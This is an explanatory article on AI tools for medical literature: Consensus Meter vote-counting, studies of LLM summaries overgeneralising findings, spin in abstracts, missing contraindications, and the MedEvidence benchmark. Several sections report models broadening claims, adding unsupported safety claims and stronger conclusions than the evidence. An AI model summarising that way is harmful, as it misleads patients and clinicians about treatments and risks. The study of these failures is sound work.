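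where C(10, k) is the number of ways to pick k trials out of ten. The chance of exactly six successes is 11.1%, of seven 4.2%, of eight 1.1%, and of nine or ten about 0.2%. These add up to roughly 17%, so five times out of six the vote fails to find a treatment effect that exists.

With 50 such trials the chance falls to about 6%, because the share that succeed tends to get closer to 40%, which is below half, as trials accumulate. If each trial had a 60% chance of detecting the effect, adding trials would make a majority more likely. The table gives the chance that more than half the trials detect a real effect, for the maximum number of papers in each Consensus mode.

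| Number of trials | 40% chance each | 60% chance each |
|---|---|---|
| 10 (Quick) | 17% | 63% |
| 20 (Pro) | 13% | 76% |
| 50 (Deep) | 6% | 90% |

Pooling works far better on the same data. If the ten weak trials are of equal size and measure the same effect, combining them makes the estimate about 3.2 times as precise (the square root of ten). At the usual 5% threshold, the pooled result would then be significant more than 99.9% of the time. Together, the ten trials would leave almost no doubt that the treatment had an effect, even though six of them would typically not have been significant on their own.

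Publication bias also complicates the count. Of the 50 weak trials, about 20 would succeed. If researchers published all 20 but only half of the other 30, a search would find 35 papers and the bar would show 57% "yes". That majority would be correct, but only because 15 trials were missing. Leaving out unsuccessful trials would also inflate the "yes" share for a treatment that does nothing.

### What a "yes" label records

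These calculations assume that "yes" means a statistically significant result, but Consensus uses a looser standard, labeling papers by what their authors appear to conclude. LITFL's *AI for Academic Research* explains that a paper can get a supportive label for an association too small to matter to a patient. Another paper can look negative only because it had too few participants. Authors can also choose how to describe a disappointing trial. If they write that a treatment "shows promise" after a non-significant result, the paper may well end up under "possibly" or "yes". In practice, the meter could therefore err in the opposite direction from the one shown in the table.

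*AI Comes for Academics. Can We Rely on It?*, a September 2025 article from the McGill Office for Science and Society, reports misleading Consensus Meter results from one writer's tests. On whether ivermectin, an antiparasitic drug, can treat cancer, the meter's bar leaned heavily towards "yes", while the text stated that there wasn't enough evidence in humans. The bar also made it look as though skin quickly absorbs fentanyl, which it doesn't, although the written answer was sound. Bars on craniosacral therapy for chronic pain and essential oils for memory were similarly skewed. The article doesn't say how many questions produced an accurate bar, so an error rate can't be calculated from these cases.

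The article attributes the generous treatment of fringe therapies partly to where their critics publish. Much of the criticism appears on blogs and podcasts and in magazines, which Consensus doesn't index. If most of the papers on a therapy are written by people who believe in it, a count of those papers will mostly measure their belief.

Small samples also make the bar unstable. With ten papers in Quick mode, replacing two "no" papers with two "yes" papers moves the "yes" share by 20 percentage points. The McGill Office for Science and Society got a favourable answer when it asked about the "benefits" of cupping and a sober one when it asked for the "scientific consensus". Consensus had used different papers for the two answers. Deep mode may be steadier, because when Tay repeated searches minutes apart, the rankings shifted only slightly and the top 10 to 20 papers overlapped strongly.

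One study can also produce several papers. Researchers may publish the main results of a trial in one paper, a longer follow-up in another and an analysis of older patients in a third. Deep mode removes duplicate records, but these are three different records about the same people. Suppose one trial with a good result leads to five papers, and three other trials find nothing and lead to one paper each. The bar would show 63% "yes", though only one of the four trials was positive. A meta-analysis complicates the count further, because it counts as only one paper, while the trials it includes may each be counted separately. Any metric that counts documents, including some used to test AI answers, can have the same problem.

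### One question, one outcome

A yes-or-no question can cover only one outcome, and the wording determines which. In Tay's example, the meter classified 16 of 17 papers (94%) as "yes" for the question "Do certain personality traits influence career success?" Much of that agreement may come from the phrasing, because "certain personality traits" could mean any traits, and a study that links any one of them to any measure of success can count as a yes.

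The question "Do compression stockings prevent blood clots on long flights?" could easily produce a bar that is nearly all "yes". The clots in those studies caused no symptoms, but the bar can't show that, a certainty grade or side effects. A user could ask about side effects separately, but would then have two bars drawn from different papers and no help weighing one against the other.

Counting papers for and against is particularly risky when the question is harm. If a drug causes a serious reaction in 1 of every 1,000 people, a trial that gives it to 50 people has about a 95% chance of recording none. Ten such trials would probably all report no serious reactions, and a bar showing that ten out of ten papers found no harm would look very reassuring. But the trials would have treated only 500 people in total, too few to rule out a 1-in-1,000 risk.

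The Consensus Meter is poorly suited to questions about access. Kratom leaf became illegal in Kansas on a particular day in July 2026, and a buyer could not have learned that from the proportion of research papers for or against.

### When the meter is a reasonable first look

Four "no" papers are hard to miss on the meter's bar, but a prose summary can leave them out without the reader noticing. The University of Northampton's library guide recommends the meter for finding evidence against a claim, which ordinary searches do poorly. In Deep mode, the written report also colours each citation by its label, from green for "yes" to red for "no", so a reader can go straight to the papers that disagree. Tay calls the meter a conversation starter and thinks it could help teach undergraduates if the teacher discusses its flaws. If the "no" papers are mostly newer than the "yes" papers, for instance,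 later work may have overturned the earlier findings.

Readers have to follow the links to benefit from them, which can take effort. Tay found that the details button didn't lead to the passage Consensus had used, so claims from the full text were hard to check. The company says the tool cannot invent papers, but TMC Library, which serves the Texas Medical Center, tells its users that it can still misread a real one. The bar doesn't show when a paper has been misread and given the wrong label.

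The meter works best as a first look at a question about one outcome in one group of people, where many separate research teams have run similar studies and a wrong first impression would do little harm. Filters can improve it. Limiting the ivermectin search to human studies would remove the mouse studies. Limiting the chess search to tier-one designs would remove all seven "yes" papers, though a new search might bring in others. The meter is a poor starting point for rare harms, for treatments studied mainly by their promoters, and for any decision about a person's own medicines.

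Clarkson University gives students two sample questions. One, "Does caffeine improve memory?", produces a meter. The other asks how caffeine compares with prescription drugs for memory in older adults with mild dementia. That is much closer to a decision a family might face, but it produces no meter because it isn't a yes-or-no question.

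## Overgeneralisation in 4,900 AI summaries of research papers

The Consensus Meter reduces each paper to a single label. A chatbot's summary can include who took part, what dose they took and for how long, but it often omits these details. This can lead to overgeneralisation, where the summary makes a broader claim than the original text. *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries from ten language models with the original texts to measure how often this happens.

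The study used 200 abstracts, the 25 most recent as of December 2023 from each of eight journals. Four were medical (the *Lancet*, the *New England Journal of Medicine*, *JAMA* and the *BMJ*) and four covered science more widely (*Nature*, *Science*, *Nature Human Behaviour* and *Psychological Science in the Public Interest*). GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek also summarised 100 full clinical papers from the medical journals. Two researchers coded the conclusions in every original and every summary as restricted or generalised. A third, who didn't know which texts came from a model, coded 100 of them and agreed closely with the first two.

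### Three ways to broaden a finding

The most common change was from a specific finding to a generic, a statement about a whole category with no number attached. "Children like sweets", for example, could mean some children, most or all. One abstract compared aspirin with enoxaparin, an injected anticoagulant, in patients who had a hip or knee replaced because of osteoarthritis. Those on aspirin had more symptomatic clots within 90 days. LLaMA 3.3 wrote that "enoxaparin is more effective than aspirin" at preventing such clots after these operations. The summary omitted the 90-day period and the osteoarthritis, so its claim also covers people who need a new hip after a fracture.

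The second change was from past to present tense. In one paper, each additional healthy factor "was associated with" a lower risk of type 2 diabetes among women who had had diabetes in pregnancy. In ChatGPT-4o's summary, every additional healthy choice "significantly lowers the risk". This wording also turns an association into a cause, an error the coding had no category for.

The third kind of overgeneralisation was turning a result into a recommendation. One abstract stated that its results supported the Mediterranean diet for people who already had heart disease. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote that the diet "should be considered as a preferred dietary approach". A single trial rarely covers everything that a panel using an Evidence-to-Decision framework would consider before making such a recommendation.

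The abstract of one trial concluded that dulaglutide, at one of two weekly doses, controlled blood sugar better than placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, without affecting their body mass index. LLaMA 3.3's summary called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for this group. It omitted the doses, the 26 weeks, the placebo and the lack of effect on body mass index, and added a safety claim that the conclusion did not contain.

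### How often the models did it

Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 already had a generalised conclusion. The table shows how many summaries out of 100 had one. For the second column, the researchers also told the model not to introduce any inaccuracies. A dash means they did not run that test.

| Model | Simple request | Request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 46 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 56 |
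| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | – |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 51 | – |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |
| Claude 2 | 19 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | – |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |

Peters and Chin-Yee report that DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 overgeneralised in 26% to 73% of cases. These figures are the numbers in the table minus the 20 abstracts that were already general, so DeepSeek's 46 becomes 26 and LLaMA's 93 becomes 73. Only the other 80 abstracts made claims that a model could broaden, and LLaMA broadened about nine in ten of them.

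Claude models did best. The paper reports that their summaries did not differ significantly from the abstracts, while ChatGPT-4.5's did. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 40 and ChatGPT-4.5 scored 41, which is no real difference with 100 abstracts per model.

Newer models mostly overgeneralised more. LLaMA's score rose from 51 to 89 between versions and Claude's from 19 to 31 to 40, although ChatGPT-4.5 scored below GPT-4 Turbo. In Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings*, Chin-Yee suggests that models may learn to overgeneralise from their training texts. Another possible cause is that the people who rate answers during training prefer ones that sound helpful and widely applicable. The study tested neither explanation.

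Asking for accuracy nearly doubled the odds of a generalised conclusion overall, though Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved. Peters and Chin-Yee compare this to people thinking of a pink elephant because they were told not to, but say the idea has yet to be tested. A prompt to "take a deep breath" and work step by step made no significant difference overall. Lowering the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, from 0.7 to 0 cut the odds of a generalised conclusion by 76%, but many chatbot apps don't let users change this setting.

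The comparison with human writers used the 100 full clinical papers, all of which had a summary in *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest that experts write for doctors. The odds of a generalised conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the AI summaries (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). The phrase "nearly five times more likely" in the paper's abstract overstates this, because odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If 40 of 100 human summaries had a generalised conclusion, the odds would be 40 to 60, and odds 4.85 times as high would mean about 76 of 100 AI summaries, which is nearly twice as many. Press officers, who have more reason to hype a finding, might also have generalised more often than the digest's writers.

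### Does broader wording mislead anyone?

The researchers took the original wording as the standard and counted departures from it, without judging whether the broader claims were wrong. Grawitch, in the online essay *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, objects that abstracts are deliberately cautious, that scientists generalise much further in their discussion sections, and that readers expect a summary to do some interpreting. Some of the coded examples support this objection. For instance, few readers would act differently because ChatGPT-3.5 wrote that caffeinated coffee "does not significantly increase" a type of extra heartbeat, where the abstract reported that it "did not result in significantly more" of them.

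Peters says in Live Science's *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details* that generalising can seem "benign, or even helpful" until someone notices that the meaning has changed. The dulaglutide summary fits that description better than the coffee one.

Abstracts may also be less cautious than Grawitch assumes. In *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026), Thelwall used an OpenAI model to rate how strongly papers in eight journals stated their main result. In six of the journals, including one on healthcare, discussions were rated less confident than abstracts. The study measured how confident the claims were, not how broad, and it covered only one publisher's journals, with no human check of the ratings. But if the pattern holds, a tool that reads only abstracts starts from an overstated claim.

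In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) varied the wording of 18 findings and asked 432 people and two chatbots to rate how widely each applied on a five-point scale. Past-tense versions scored 0.36 points lower than generics. The drop was 0.49 points larger among psychologists than among laypeople, and an earlier study of lay readers had found no difference. The objection about tense is therefore partly right, especially for the public, but it doesn't justify leaving out which patients were studied or what dose they received.

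Peters and colleagues also asked people and ChatGPT-5 how best to report a statistically significant, medium-sized result. Only 6% of the people chose "XYZ is an effective treatment", while 64% preferred "This study suggests that XYZ is an effective treatment". ChatGPT-5 chose the unqualified version 52% of the time.

### When the patients disappear from two papers

Missing details are most harmful when someone combines several summaries. Zeevi, Jensen and Strome (2026) point out in *When Scientific Contradictions Are Lost in Translation* that if one paper reports that a drug raises a protein and another reports that it lowers it, the papers contradict each other only if their experiments are comparable. Both could be true if the dose, tissue or time point differed.

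Carotid surgery, for example, helps patients with severe disease but appears to harm those with mild disease. Summaries of one trial in each group could read "carotid surgery is effective" and "carotid surgery is harmful", which would look like a scientific dispute. A GRADE reviewer who saw only the summaries would have to lower the certainty of the evidence for unexplained inconsistency, even though the papers contained the explanation.

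Trials can also look more alike than they are. Suppose one trial tests a sleeping tablet for two weeks in adults under 50, and another tests it for a year in people over 75. If both summaries say that the tablet improves sleep, the second trial looks like a successful repeat of the first, even though each is the only evidence for its own group and nobody has tested a year's use in younger adults.

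Tests on the MedEvidence benchmark show that models also make mistakes when combining studies even when they are given the details, and their expectations may be one reason. Zeevi and colleagues presented 48 puzzles as reports from invented laboratories. In each, one answer fitted the evidence best, and another fitted slightly less well but agreed with what a biologist would expect. Claude Opus 5 gave the best-fitting answer in 27% of cases, and in 79% after the researchers removed the biological preference. With the preference left in, it reached 92% when the prompt asked for a formal representation and explained that two laboratories had run each experiment. GPT-5.6 Sol's results changed less, from 65% with the preference to 77% without it, and the difference could be due to chance.

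### Evidence on newer models

All ten models in the 2025 study are now old, and no one appears to have formally replicated it on 2026 models. Grawitch tried the study's prompts on ChatGPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and did not reliably see the same overgeneralisation, but this was an informal test on one paper.

The closest large test covers AI-written research reports that draw on many documents, and it is not specific to health. In *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) extracted each report's main conclusions and searched the cited documents for evidence that supported, limited or contradicted them. A language model then scored each conclusion from 1 (faithful) to 5, with 3 or more meaning materially stronger or broader than the evidence. Across four sets of questions, 23–32% of conclusions from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and Sol scored 3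 or more, compared with 45–54% from Claude Opus 5.5 and 85–93% from Gemini Deep Research.

Grawitch's objection is weaker here because the summaries are judged against the evidence, not the wording of an abstract. The ranking of models has also changed since 2025, when Peters and Chin-Yee recommended Claude for summarising science. On this test, summaries from OpenAI's models were clearly more restrained.

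In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 14 recent models 222 questions about heart and diabetes guidelines and told them to back every claim with an exact quotation. Claude Opus 5 supplied one for 98% of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1% of the claims. When the researchers searched the same guideline sections for better quotations, the share of fully supported claims rose to 85.1%. Most of the claims therefore had support in the guidelines, but a doctor checking only the quotations supplied would often have missed it.

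### When the abstract itself is misleading

A summary can follow an abstract faithfully and still mislead, because many abstracts contain spin, wording that makes a trial's results look better than they are. A model that copied such an abstract word for word would get a perfect score in the 2025 study. *Detecting Spin in Clinical Trials with Large Language Models* (Ajdovec, Robnik-Šikonja and Šuster, 2026) lists three main kinds of spin: reporting results selectively, drawing conclusions that the results don't support, and extending them to people the trial did not study. The last is overgeneralisation in the trial paper itself. Ajdovec and colleagues cite audits that found spin in 47% to 71% of abstracts from trials that failed to confirm their hypothesis, depending on the field.

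In *Caught in the Web of Words*, Yun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested 22 models on 30 cancer trial abstracts that contained spin, and on versions of the same abstracts that earlier researchers had rewritten to remove it. In one pair, the original concludes that a treatment was "at least as effective" as its comparator, while the rewrite concludes that it was "not more effective". The models rated how likely each treatment was to benefit patients on a scale from 0 to 10. Spin raised their ratings by an average of 3.38 points, compared with 0.71 for human experts in the earlier research.

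The spin also remained when the models rewrote the abstracts in plain language. Three models rated the treatments in these rewrites 2.5 to 4.3 points higher when the original abstract had spin. No lay readers took part, so the effect on patients is unknown.

Many of the models could recognise spin when asked, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet classified 97% of the abstracts correctly. Asking a model to check for spin before it rated the treatment cut spin's average effect from 3.38 points to 1.14. The same prompt helped less on 150 abstracts from other specialties, for which GPT-4o had written the spin-free versions. Even so, telling a model what to look for seems to work better than simply asking it to be accurate.

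Showing a model more of the abstract also helps. In *Large Language Models for Supporting Clear Writing and Detecting Spin*, OpenAI's o1 classified 250 cancer trials as positive or negative. It scored 0.93 when given only the conclusions and 0.98 when also given the methods and results, where 1 is perfect.

### Ten headache specialists against three models

Doctors usually want an answer drawn from many papers. *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* (Lozano, Ihara and colleagues, 2026) compared experts with AI on that task. Ten specialists each answered one clinical question in 200 to 300 words. Claude Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 answered the same questions from abstracts in the PubMed database. Each specialist then rated all four answers to five questions other than their own, without knowing who had written them.

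The experts' summaries scored highest for usefulness, at 8.14 out of 10, ahead of Sonnet (7.34), GPT-4o (6.60) and Llama (6.12). The gap with Sonnet could be due to chance, and the two were almost level on correctness, at 9.14 and 9.12. Reviewers ranked the expert's summary first in 26 of 50 comparisons and an AI summary first in the other 24. The models had been asked for doses, and one reviewer who correctly identified the expert's text thought GPT-4o's was "perhaps more useful as it gave dosing ranges".

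These AI summaries date from early 2025, but newer models show a similar pattern outside medicine. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026), people ranked human summaries above those of five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, in 66% to 90% of comparisons. They rated the human summaries more faithful and informative, but GPT's and Claude's more coherent.

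The headache specialists also complained that some summaries were "just listing stuff rather than making recommendations". The 2025 study would have counted some such recommendations as errors. The two positions are compatible, because a specialist who knows the field has grounds for giving advice, while a model summarising one abstract does not.

On controversial topics, the reviewers valued judgement even when it was unreferenced. They praised summaries that explained more than the basic contraindications, mentioned ongoing trials, or stated that "it is too premature to draw any definitive conclusion". The comparison may understate what experts can add on these topics, because their instructions asked them to avoid opinions that might be too controversial.

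## LABEL: why models know what a drug treats better than who must avoid it

The headache specialists liked summaries that explained more than a drug's basic contraindications, which are conditions that make the drug too dangerous to give. For example, myasthenia gravis, a disease that weakens the muscles, is a contraindication for the antibiotic ciprofloxacin, which can make the weakness worse. An indication is a condition that a drug treats, such as type 2 diabetes for metformin.

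Rayeed, Stewart and Ma (2026), in *LABEL*, measured how often ordinary medical writing includes a drug's indications (what it treats) and contraindications (who must avoid it), then tested language models on both. Indications appeared in Wikipedia and research abstracts about twice as often as contraindications. A summary drawn from those texts can therefore be one-sided even if the model adds no bias of its own.

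### Comparing each drug with itself

Rayeed and colleagues took the facts from PrimeKG, a public database of links between drugs, diseases and genes. They used 574 drugs that had a long enough Wikipedia article and at least three indications and three contraindications in PrimeKG. For each drug, they picked three of each at random, which gave 1,722 indications and 1,722 contraindications. They also collected each drug's Wikipedia article and up to 40 PubMed abstracts, half from a search about treatment and half from a search about harm.

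A program then searched the drug's texts for the name of each disease. For type 1 diabetes mellitus, the alternative name "juvenile diabetes" counted as a match, but "diabetes" alone did not because it doesn't identify the type.

Comparing indications and contraindications from different drugs could mislead, because a famous drug has a long article and thousands of papers, which are likely to cover both its uses and its dangers. If most of the indications came from famous drugs and most of the contraindications from obscure ones, the indications would look better documented for that reason alone. When three facts of each kind come from the same drug, its fame raises both counts.

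These are the six facts for ciprofloxacin:

| Fact | Kind | Wikipedia | PubMed abstracts | Official US label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infectious diarrhoeal disease | Indication | Missing | Missing | Missing |
| Shigellosis | Indication | Missing | Found | Missing |
| Conjunctivitis | Indication | Missing | Missing | Found |
| Peripheral neuropathy | Contraindication | Missing | Found | Found |
| Adult-onset myasthenia gravis | Contraindication | Broader term only | Broader term only | Broader term only |
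| Periarthritis | Contraindication | Broader term only | Broader term only | Broader term only |

Wikipedia and PubMed together contain one of the three indications and one of the three contraindications. The odds ratio for a single drug is

OR = (indications found × contraindications missing) / (indications missing × contraindications found)

For ciprofloxacin, the odds ratio is (1 × 2) / (2 × 1) = 1, so this drug shows no gap. For an invented drug with two of its three indications and one of its three contraindications in the texts, the odds ratio is (2 × 2) / (1 × 1) = 4.

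Rayeed and colleagues pooled the drugs with the Mantel-Haenszel method. When every drug contributes the same number of facts, this means adding up the top halves and the bottom halves separately before dividing:

pooled OR = Σ (indications found × contraindications missing) / Σ (indications missing × contraindications found)

For the two drugs above, that is (2 + 4) / (2 + 1) = 2, so for the same drug, the odds of finding a benefit in the texts are twice the odds of finding a contraindication.

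### Benefits and contraindications in print

| Source | Indications found | Contraindications found | Pooled odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 20.3% | 9.8% | 2.43 |
| PubMed abstracts | 26.3% | 11.4% | 2.77 |
| Wikipedia and PubMed together | 29.0% | 15.9% | 2.19 |
| Official US labels (472 drugs) | 23.7% | 22.9% | 1.05 |

The last row covers the prescribing information that manufacturers must publish for drugs sold in the United States. It shows almost no gap, so contraindications are not missing simply because they are too obscure for anyone to write down.

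A PubMed search on the drug's name alone had found 10.2% of contraindications, and devoting half of the abstracts to harm raised that only to 11.4%. Papers on toxicity seldom list the existing illnesses that rule a drug out.

Crude name matching doesn't seem to have created the gap. Unrelated diseases matched a drug's Wikipedia article only about 1% of the time. When Rayeed and colleagues ran the program on two kinds of benefit from another database, it found 57.3% of one and 56.1% of the other. The absolute percentages are probably too low, though. For example, ciprofloxacin's label has a prominent warning about myasthenia gravis, which the study counted as missing because PrimeKG lists the adult-onset form.

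The word "contraindication" also has a broader meaning here than in a clinic. Four people read 160 of the matching sentences from Wikipedia and the labels. Of the sentences about contraindications, 10% to 11% were formal prohibitions and more than 80% were warnings, such as a statement that the painkiller ketorolac raises the risk of a heart attack.

A more serious complication is that PrimeKG lists more than three times as many contraindications as indications. An article can easily cover four uses, but few would cover thirty warnings. Rayeed and colleagues adjusted for the length of each drug's list and still found a gap in Wikipedia and PubMed, but the adjusted figures imply an odds ratio of about 1.4, well below 2.19. Where a drug had 13 or more entries of a given type, the gap was small enough to be due to chance. Much of the twofold difference therefore seems to come from long lists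 of warnings that articles rarely include in full, though the omissions matter just as much to a patient whose condition is left out.

### What models remember

Rayeed and colleagues next tested five sizes of Qwen2.5, an open model, on a separate set of 600 indications and 600 contraindications. Each question had five possible answers, so guessing would give 20%. The smallest model had 0.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and the largest had 14 billion. Accuracy on indications rose from 31.5% with the smallest model to 49.8% with the largest, while accuracy on contraindications rose from 22.2% to 27.2%.

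Their explanation is that larger models learn more of what is in print, and contraindications are mostly not in print. Their breakdown only partly supports this. Among facts found in Wikipedia, the largest model got 84.2% of indications right but only 40.0% of contraindications. Among facts missing from Wikipedia, it got 42.9% of indications and 26.2% of contraindications right. If Wikipedia had contained as large a share of the contraindications as of the indications, and the model's accuracy within each group had stayed the same, its score on contraindications would have risen only to about 28.5%.

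Whether a fact appears in Wikipedia at all therefore explains very little of the nearly 23-point gap. How often and how prominently it appears may explain more, since articles usually open with a drug's uses and put warnings in long lists. Rayeed and colleagues acknowledge that they have shown a correlation and could not examine the models' training data.

The gap persisted in a harder test, where the wrong answers were mostly closely related to the right one and models could choose "Not enough information to tell". Qwen2.5-7B got 56.0% of indications and 25.1% of contraindications right. OLMo-2-7B got 56.0% and 33.0%, and Granite-3.1-8B got 58.7% and 12.8%. Qwen and Granite declined to answer more than half of the contraindication questions, which is safer than guessing. OLMo seldom declined and got 64% of those questions wrong.

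### What models do with a written warning

The same three models then answered with a passage from Wikipedia and PubMed in front of them. When the passage contained the answer, accuracy rose by 14.2 points on contraindications and 11.1 points on indications. Rayeed and colleagues conclude that models use written safety facts just as well as written benefits. The gains were indeed similar, but the final scores were far apart:

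| Average of the three models, when the passage contains the answer | Without the passage | With the passage |
|---|---|---|
| Indications | 76.9% | 88.0% |
| Contraindications | 31.3% | 45.6% |

Even when the passage named the disease, the models missed more than half of the contraindication questions. They chose "Not enough information" on 42% of them, compared with 6% of indication questions. Some of those answers may have been reasonable, because the question asked which patients must not be given the drug, and a sentence warning that ketorolac raises the risk of a heart attack doesn't quite answer that.

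Models do better with plainer statements. In *Aligning Multimodal Patient Evidence with Biomedical Knowledge Graphs for Clinical LLMs*, Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) tested a newer model, Qwen3.5-35B, on yes-or-no questions from the same database, where guessing would score 50%. From memory, the model scored 92.5% on indications and 53.7% on contraindications. When it could consult the drug's complete list of database entries, it scored 98.8% and 95.8%. Looking up an entry in a list is easier than interpreting an article, but the result shows that the model could apply a contraindication once it was stated plainly.

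The model did worse on questions about side effects when it was given an incomplete list than when it had no list, scoring about 72% from memory and 64% with a list cut off at 12 entries. Drugs in the database had a median of 43 side effects, so when the correct answer was "yes", the short list omitted the side effect in question 78% of the time. The model apparently treated a missing entry as evidence that the drug didn't have that side effect. A patient who reads a summary that lists three side effects could easily make the same mistake.

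### Sending safety questions to the label

A tool that uses retrieval-augmented generation could retrieve the drug's official label whenever a question is about safety. Rayeed and colleagues tested this on 346 contraindication questions by replacing the passage from Wikipedia and PubMed with one of the same maximum length from the label. On the 135 questions that the label answered, accuracy rose by 15.8 points, from 40.0% to 55.8%. On the other 211, it fell by 4.9 points. Across all 346, accuracy rose by 3.2 points, which could be due to chance.

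A tool therefore gains the headline 15.8 points when the label contains the fact, which it usually didn't in this test. Rayeed and colleagues suggest that a tool should first check whether the label mentions the condition, and decline to answer if it doesn't. They also advise against using labels for every question, because accuracy on indications fell by 6.6 points when the models read them.

A developer would need to index the whole label, because the "Contraindications" section contained only 2.6% of PrimeKG's contraindications. Most of the warnings are in other sections. The tool would also have to check which ingredient a warning belongs to. A search for tretinoin can return the label of a gel that also contains clindamycin, and the gel's warning about bowel disease is there because of the clindamycin. The tool would also have to work out from the user's wording whether a question is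 about safety, which the researchers already knew in the experiment. The approach can't help with products that have no approved label, such as 7-OH.

### Larger models and a faulty answer key

The models in the LABEL study are small and were already old when it appeared. The closest comparison for larger models comes from *MHGraphBench* (Liu, Ni and colleagues, 2026), which tested them on psychiatric conditions. GPT-4.1 correctly answered 78.1% of questions involving indications and 43.6% of those involving contraindications. The figures were 77.9% and 38.0% for GPT-5.1, and 51.9% and 31.8% for GPT-5.2. These scores combine several question formats, and *MHGraphBench* did not compare the two kinds of fact within each drug.

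They also took their answer key from PrimeKG, as the other two studies did, and some of its contraindications are wrong. Du and colleagues compared the database with prescriptions from nearly 184,000 hospital admissions. They found 649 contraindications that doctors consistently respected and 1,817 that they consistently went against. Frequent prescribing doesn't prove that a drug is safe, since very ill patients get many drugs. But some entries are clearly errors. For example, PrimeKG lists fondaparinux as contraindicated for a clotting disorder caused by heparin, although it is a standard treatment for that disorder. A model that answered this correctly would be marked wrong, so all three studies probably underestimate how well models identify contraindications.

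*WHBench* (Maurya, Govindgari and Kumar, 2026) avoided the database by using clinicians' reference answers to 47 questions about women's health. It tested 22 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and used another language model to score their answers. The share of answers that dealt adequately with contraindications ranged from 18.4% to 94.3% across models. There was no matching score for benefits. Models did worst on patients' social circumstances, including insurance, where none passed more than 19.1% of the time. Their answers may therefore omit access more often than safety.

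*First, do NOHARM* (2025) introduced a benchmark for AI medical advice that counts harm from what an answer leaves out as well as from what it recommends. Across 20 language models and four clinical AI tools, omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors, according to a summary in *No-Harm-Jury* (2026). That figure includes every kind of omission, such as failing to recommend a needed test, so it doesn't show how many of the errors were missing contraindications.

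In the healthcare experiment in *Directional AI Advice* (2026), the chatbot did usually add a caution when it discussed medication. In a follow-up comparison, every model was more cautious about medication than about diagnostic tests, which the models recommended without any caution in 92% to 99% of mentions. But someone with myasthenia gravis wouldn't learn from a general warning about side effects that they should avoid ciprofloxacin.

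The strongest models of late 2026 may have a much smaller gap than Qwen2.5, but nobody seems to have published a test that gives them matched questions about the benefits and contraindications of the same drugs.

### Harms that never reach the published paper

Wikipedia editors and language models can only repeat what researchers publish, and researchers often leave harms out. In *Reporting of Adverse Events in Published and Unpublished Studies*, Golder, Loke and colleagues (2016) reviewed comparisons between journal articles and unpublished documents from the same studies, such as company reports and registry entries. A median of 46% of the published versions had information on adverse events, which are harmful events during or after treatment, whether or not the treatment caused them. The median for unpublished versions was 95%. In the comparisons that counted individual events, someone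 who read only the published versions would have missed a median of 64% of the events (range 43% to 100%).

Most of these comparisons covered a single drug or class of drugs, and researchers who find a large discrepancy may be more likely to publish it. Golder and colleagues also found that adding unpublished results to 20 pooled analyses made 15 of them more precise, but in most cases didn't markedly change the direction or statistical significance of the risk. Published papers may therefore often be right about whether a treatment raises a particular risk while omitting much of the detail about what happened to patients.

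Some trial reports omit basic information about harms. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to reporting randomised trials, cites a review of 133 trial reports published in six general medical journals in 2006 and 2007. Although 89% of them mentioned adverse events, 27% gave no information on severe ones, and 48% gave none on patients who left the trial because of an adverse event.

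Systematic reviews inherit these gaps. An analysis of 322 reviews, cited in *Why clinical trial outcomes fail to translate into benefits for patients*, found that 79% lacked full data on the main harm they had set out to study, mostly because of poor reporting. A model could summarise such a review accurately and still give a lopsided account of the treatment.

Cochrane keeps an empty row for an outcome that nobody measured. This would at least mark the gap for a model, but it depends on reviewers having planned to look for harms. In *Assessment of the reporting of harms in systematic reviews focused on hallucinogens*, Ray, Rowsey and colleagues (2025) examined 32 reviews of drugs that some researchers hope to use as psychiatric treatments. Only two reported having decided in advance how to collect, grade or analyse data on harms.

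## MedEvidence: do models reach the reviewers' conclusions from the same studies?

An AI tool can answer a medical question wrongly because it never found the right studies, or because it found them and drew the wrong conclusion. A test of the whole tool can't easily separate these errors. In *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?*, Polzak, Lozano and colleagues (2026) removed the search step. Using a benchmark called MedEvidence, they gave 25 language models the studies that Cochrane reviewers had selected and checked whether the models reached the reviewers' conclusions. The best model did so on 62.4% of the questions.

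### Turning reviews into questions

Marking a free-text summary takes an expert. Polzak and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Wallace and colleagues in which software older than today's large language models summarised the trials behind Cochrane reviews, and experts had to judge whether the summaries were right. MedEvidence questions have fixed answers, so a program can mark the models' responses.

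Three annotators went through the "Main results" part of review abstracts and turned single findings into questions. Each question asks whether an outcome is higher, lower or the same with one treatment than with another. The reviewers' wording determined the correct answer:

- higher or lower, if they reported a difference, even with a qualifier such as "may reduce"
- no difference, if they wrote "no difference" or "no significant difference"
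- uncertain effect, if they had analysed data but were too unsure to draw a conclusion
- insufficient data, if they wrote that no study had enough data to analyse.

MedEvidence has 284 questions from 100 reviews, which drew on 329 articles. The models got the full text of 114 articles and the abstracts of the rest.

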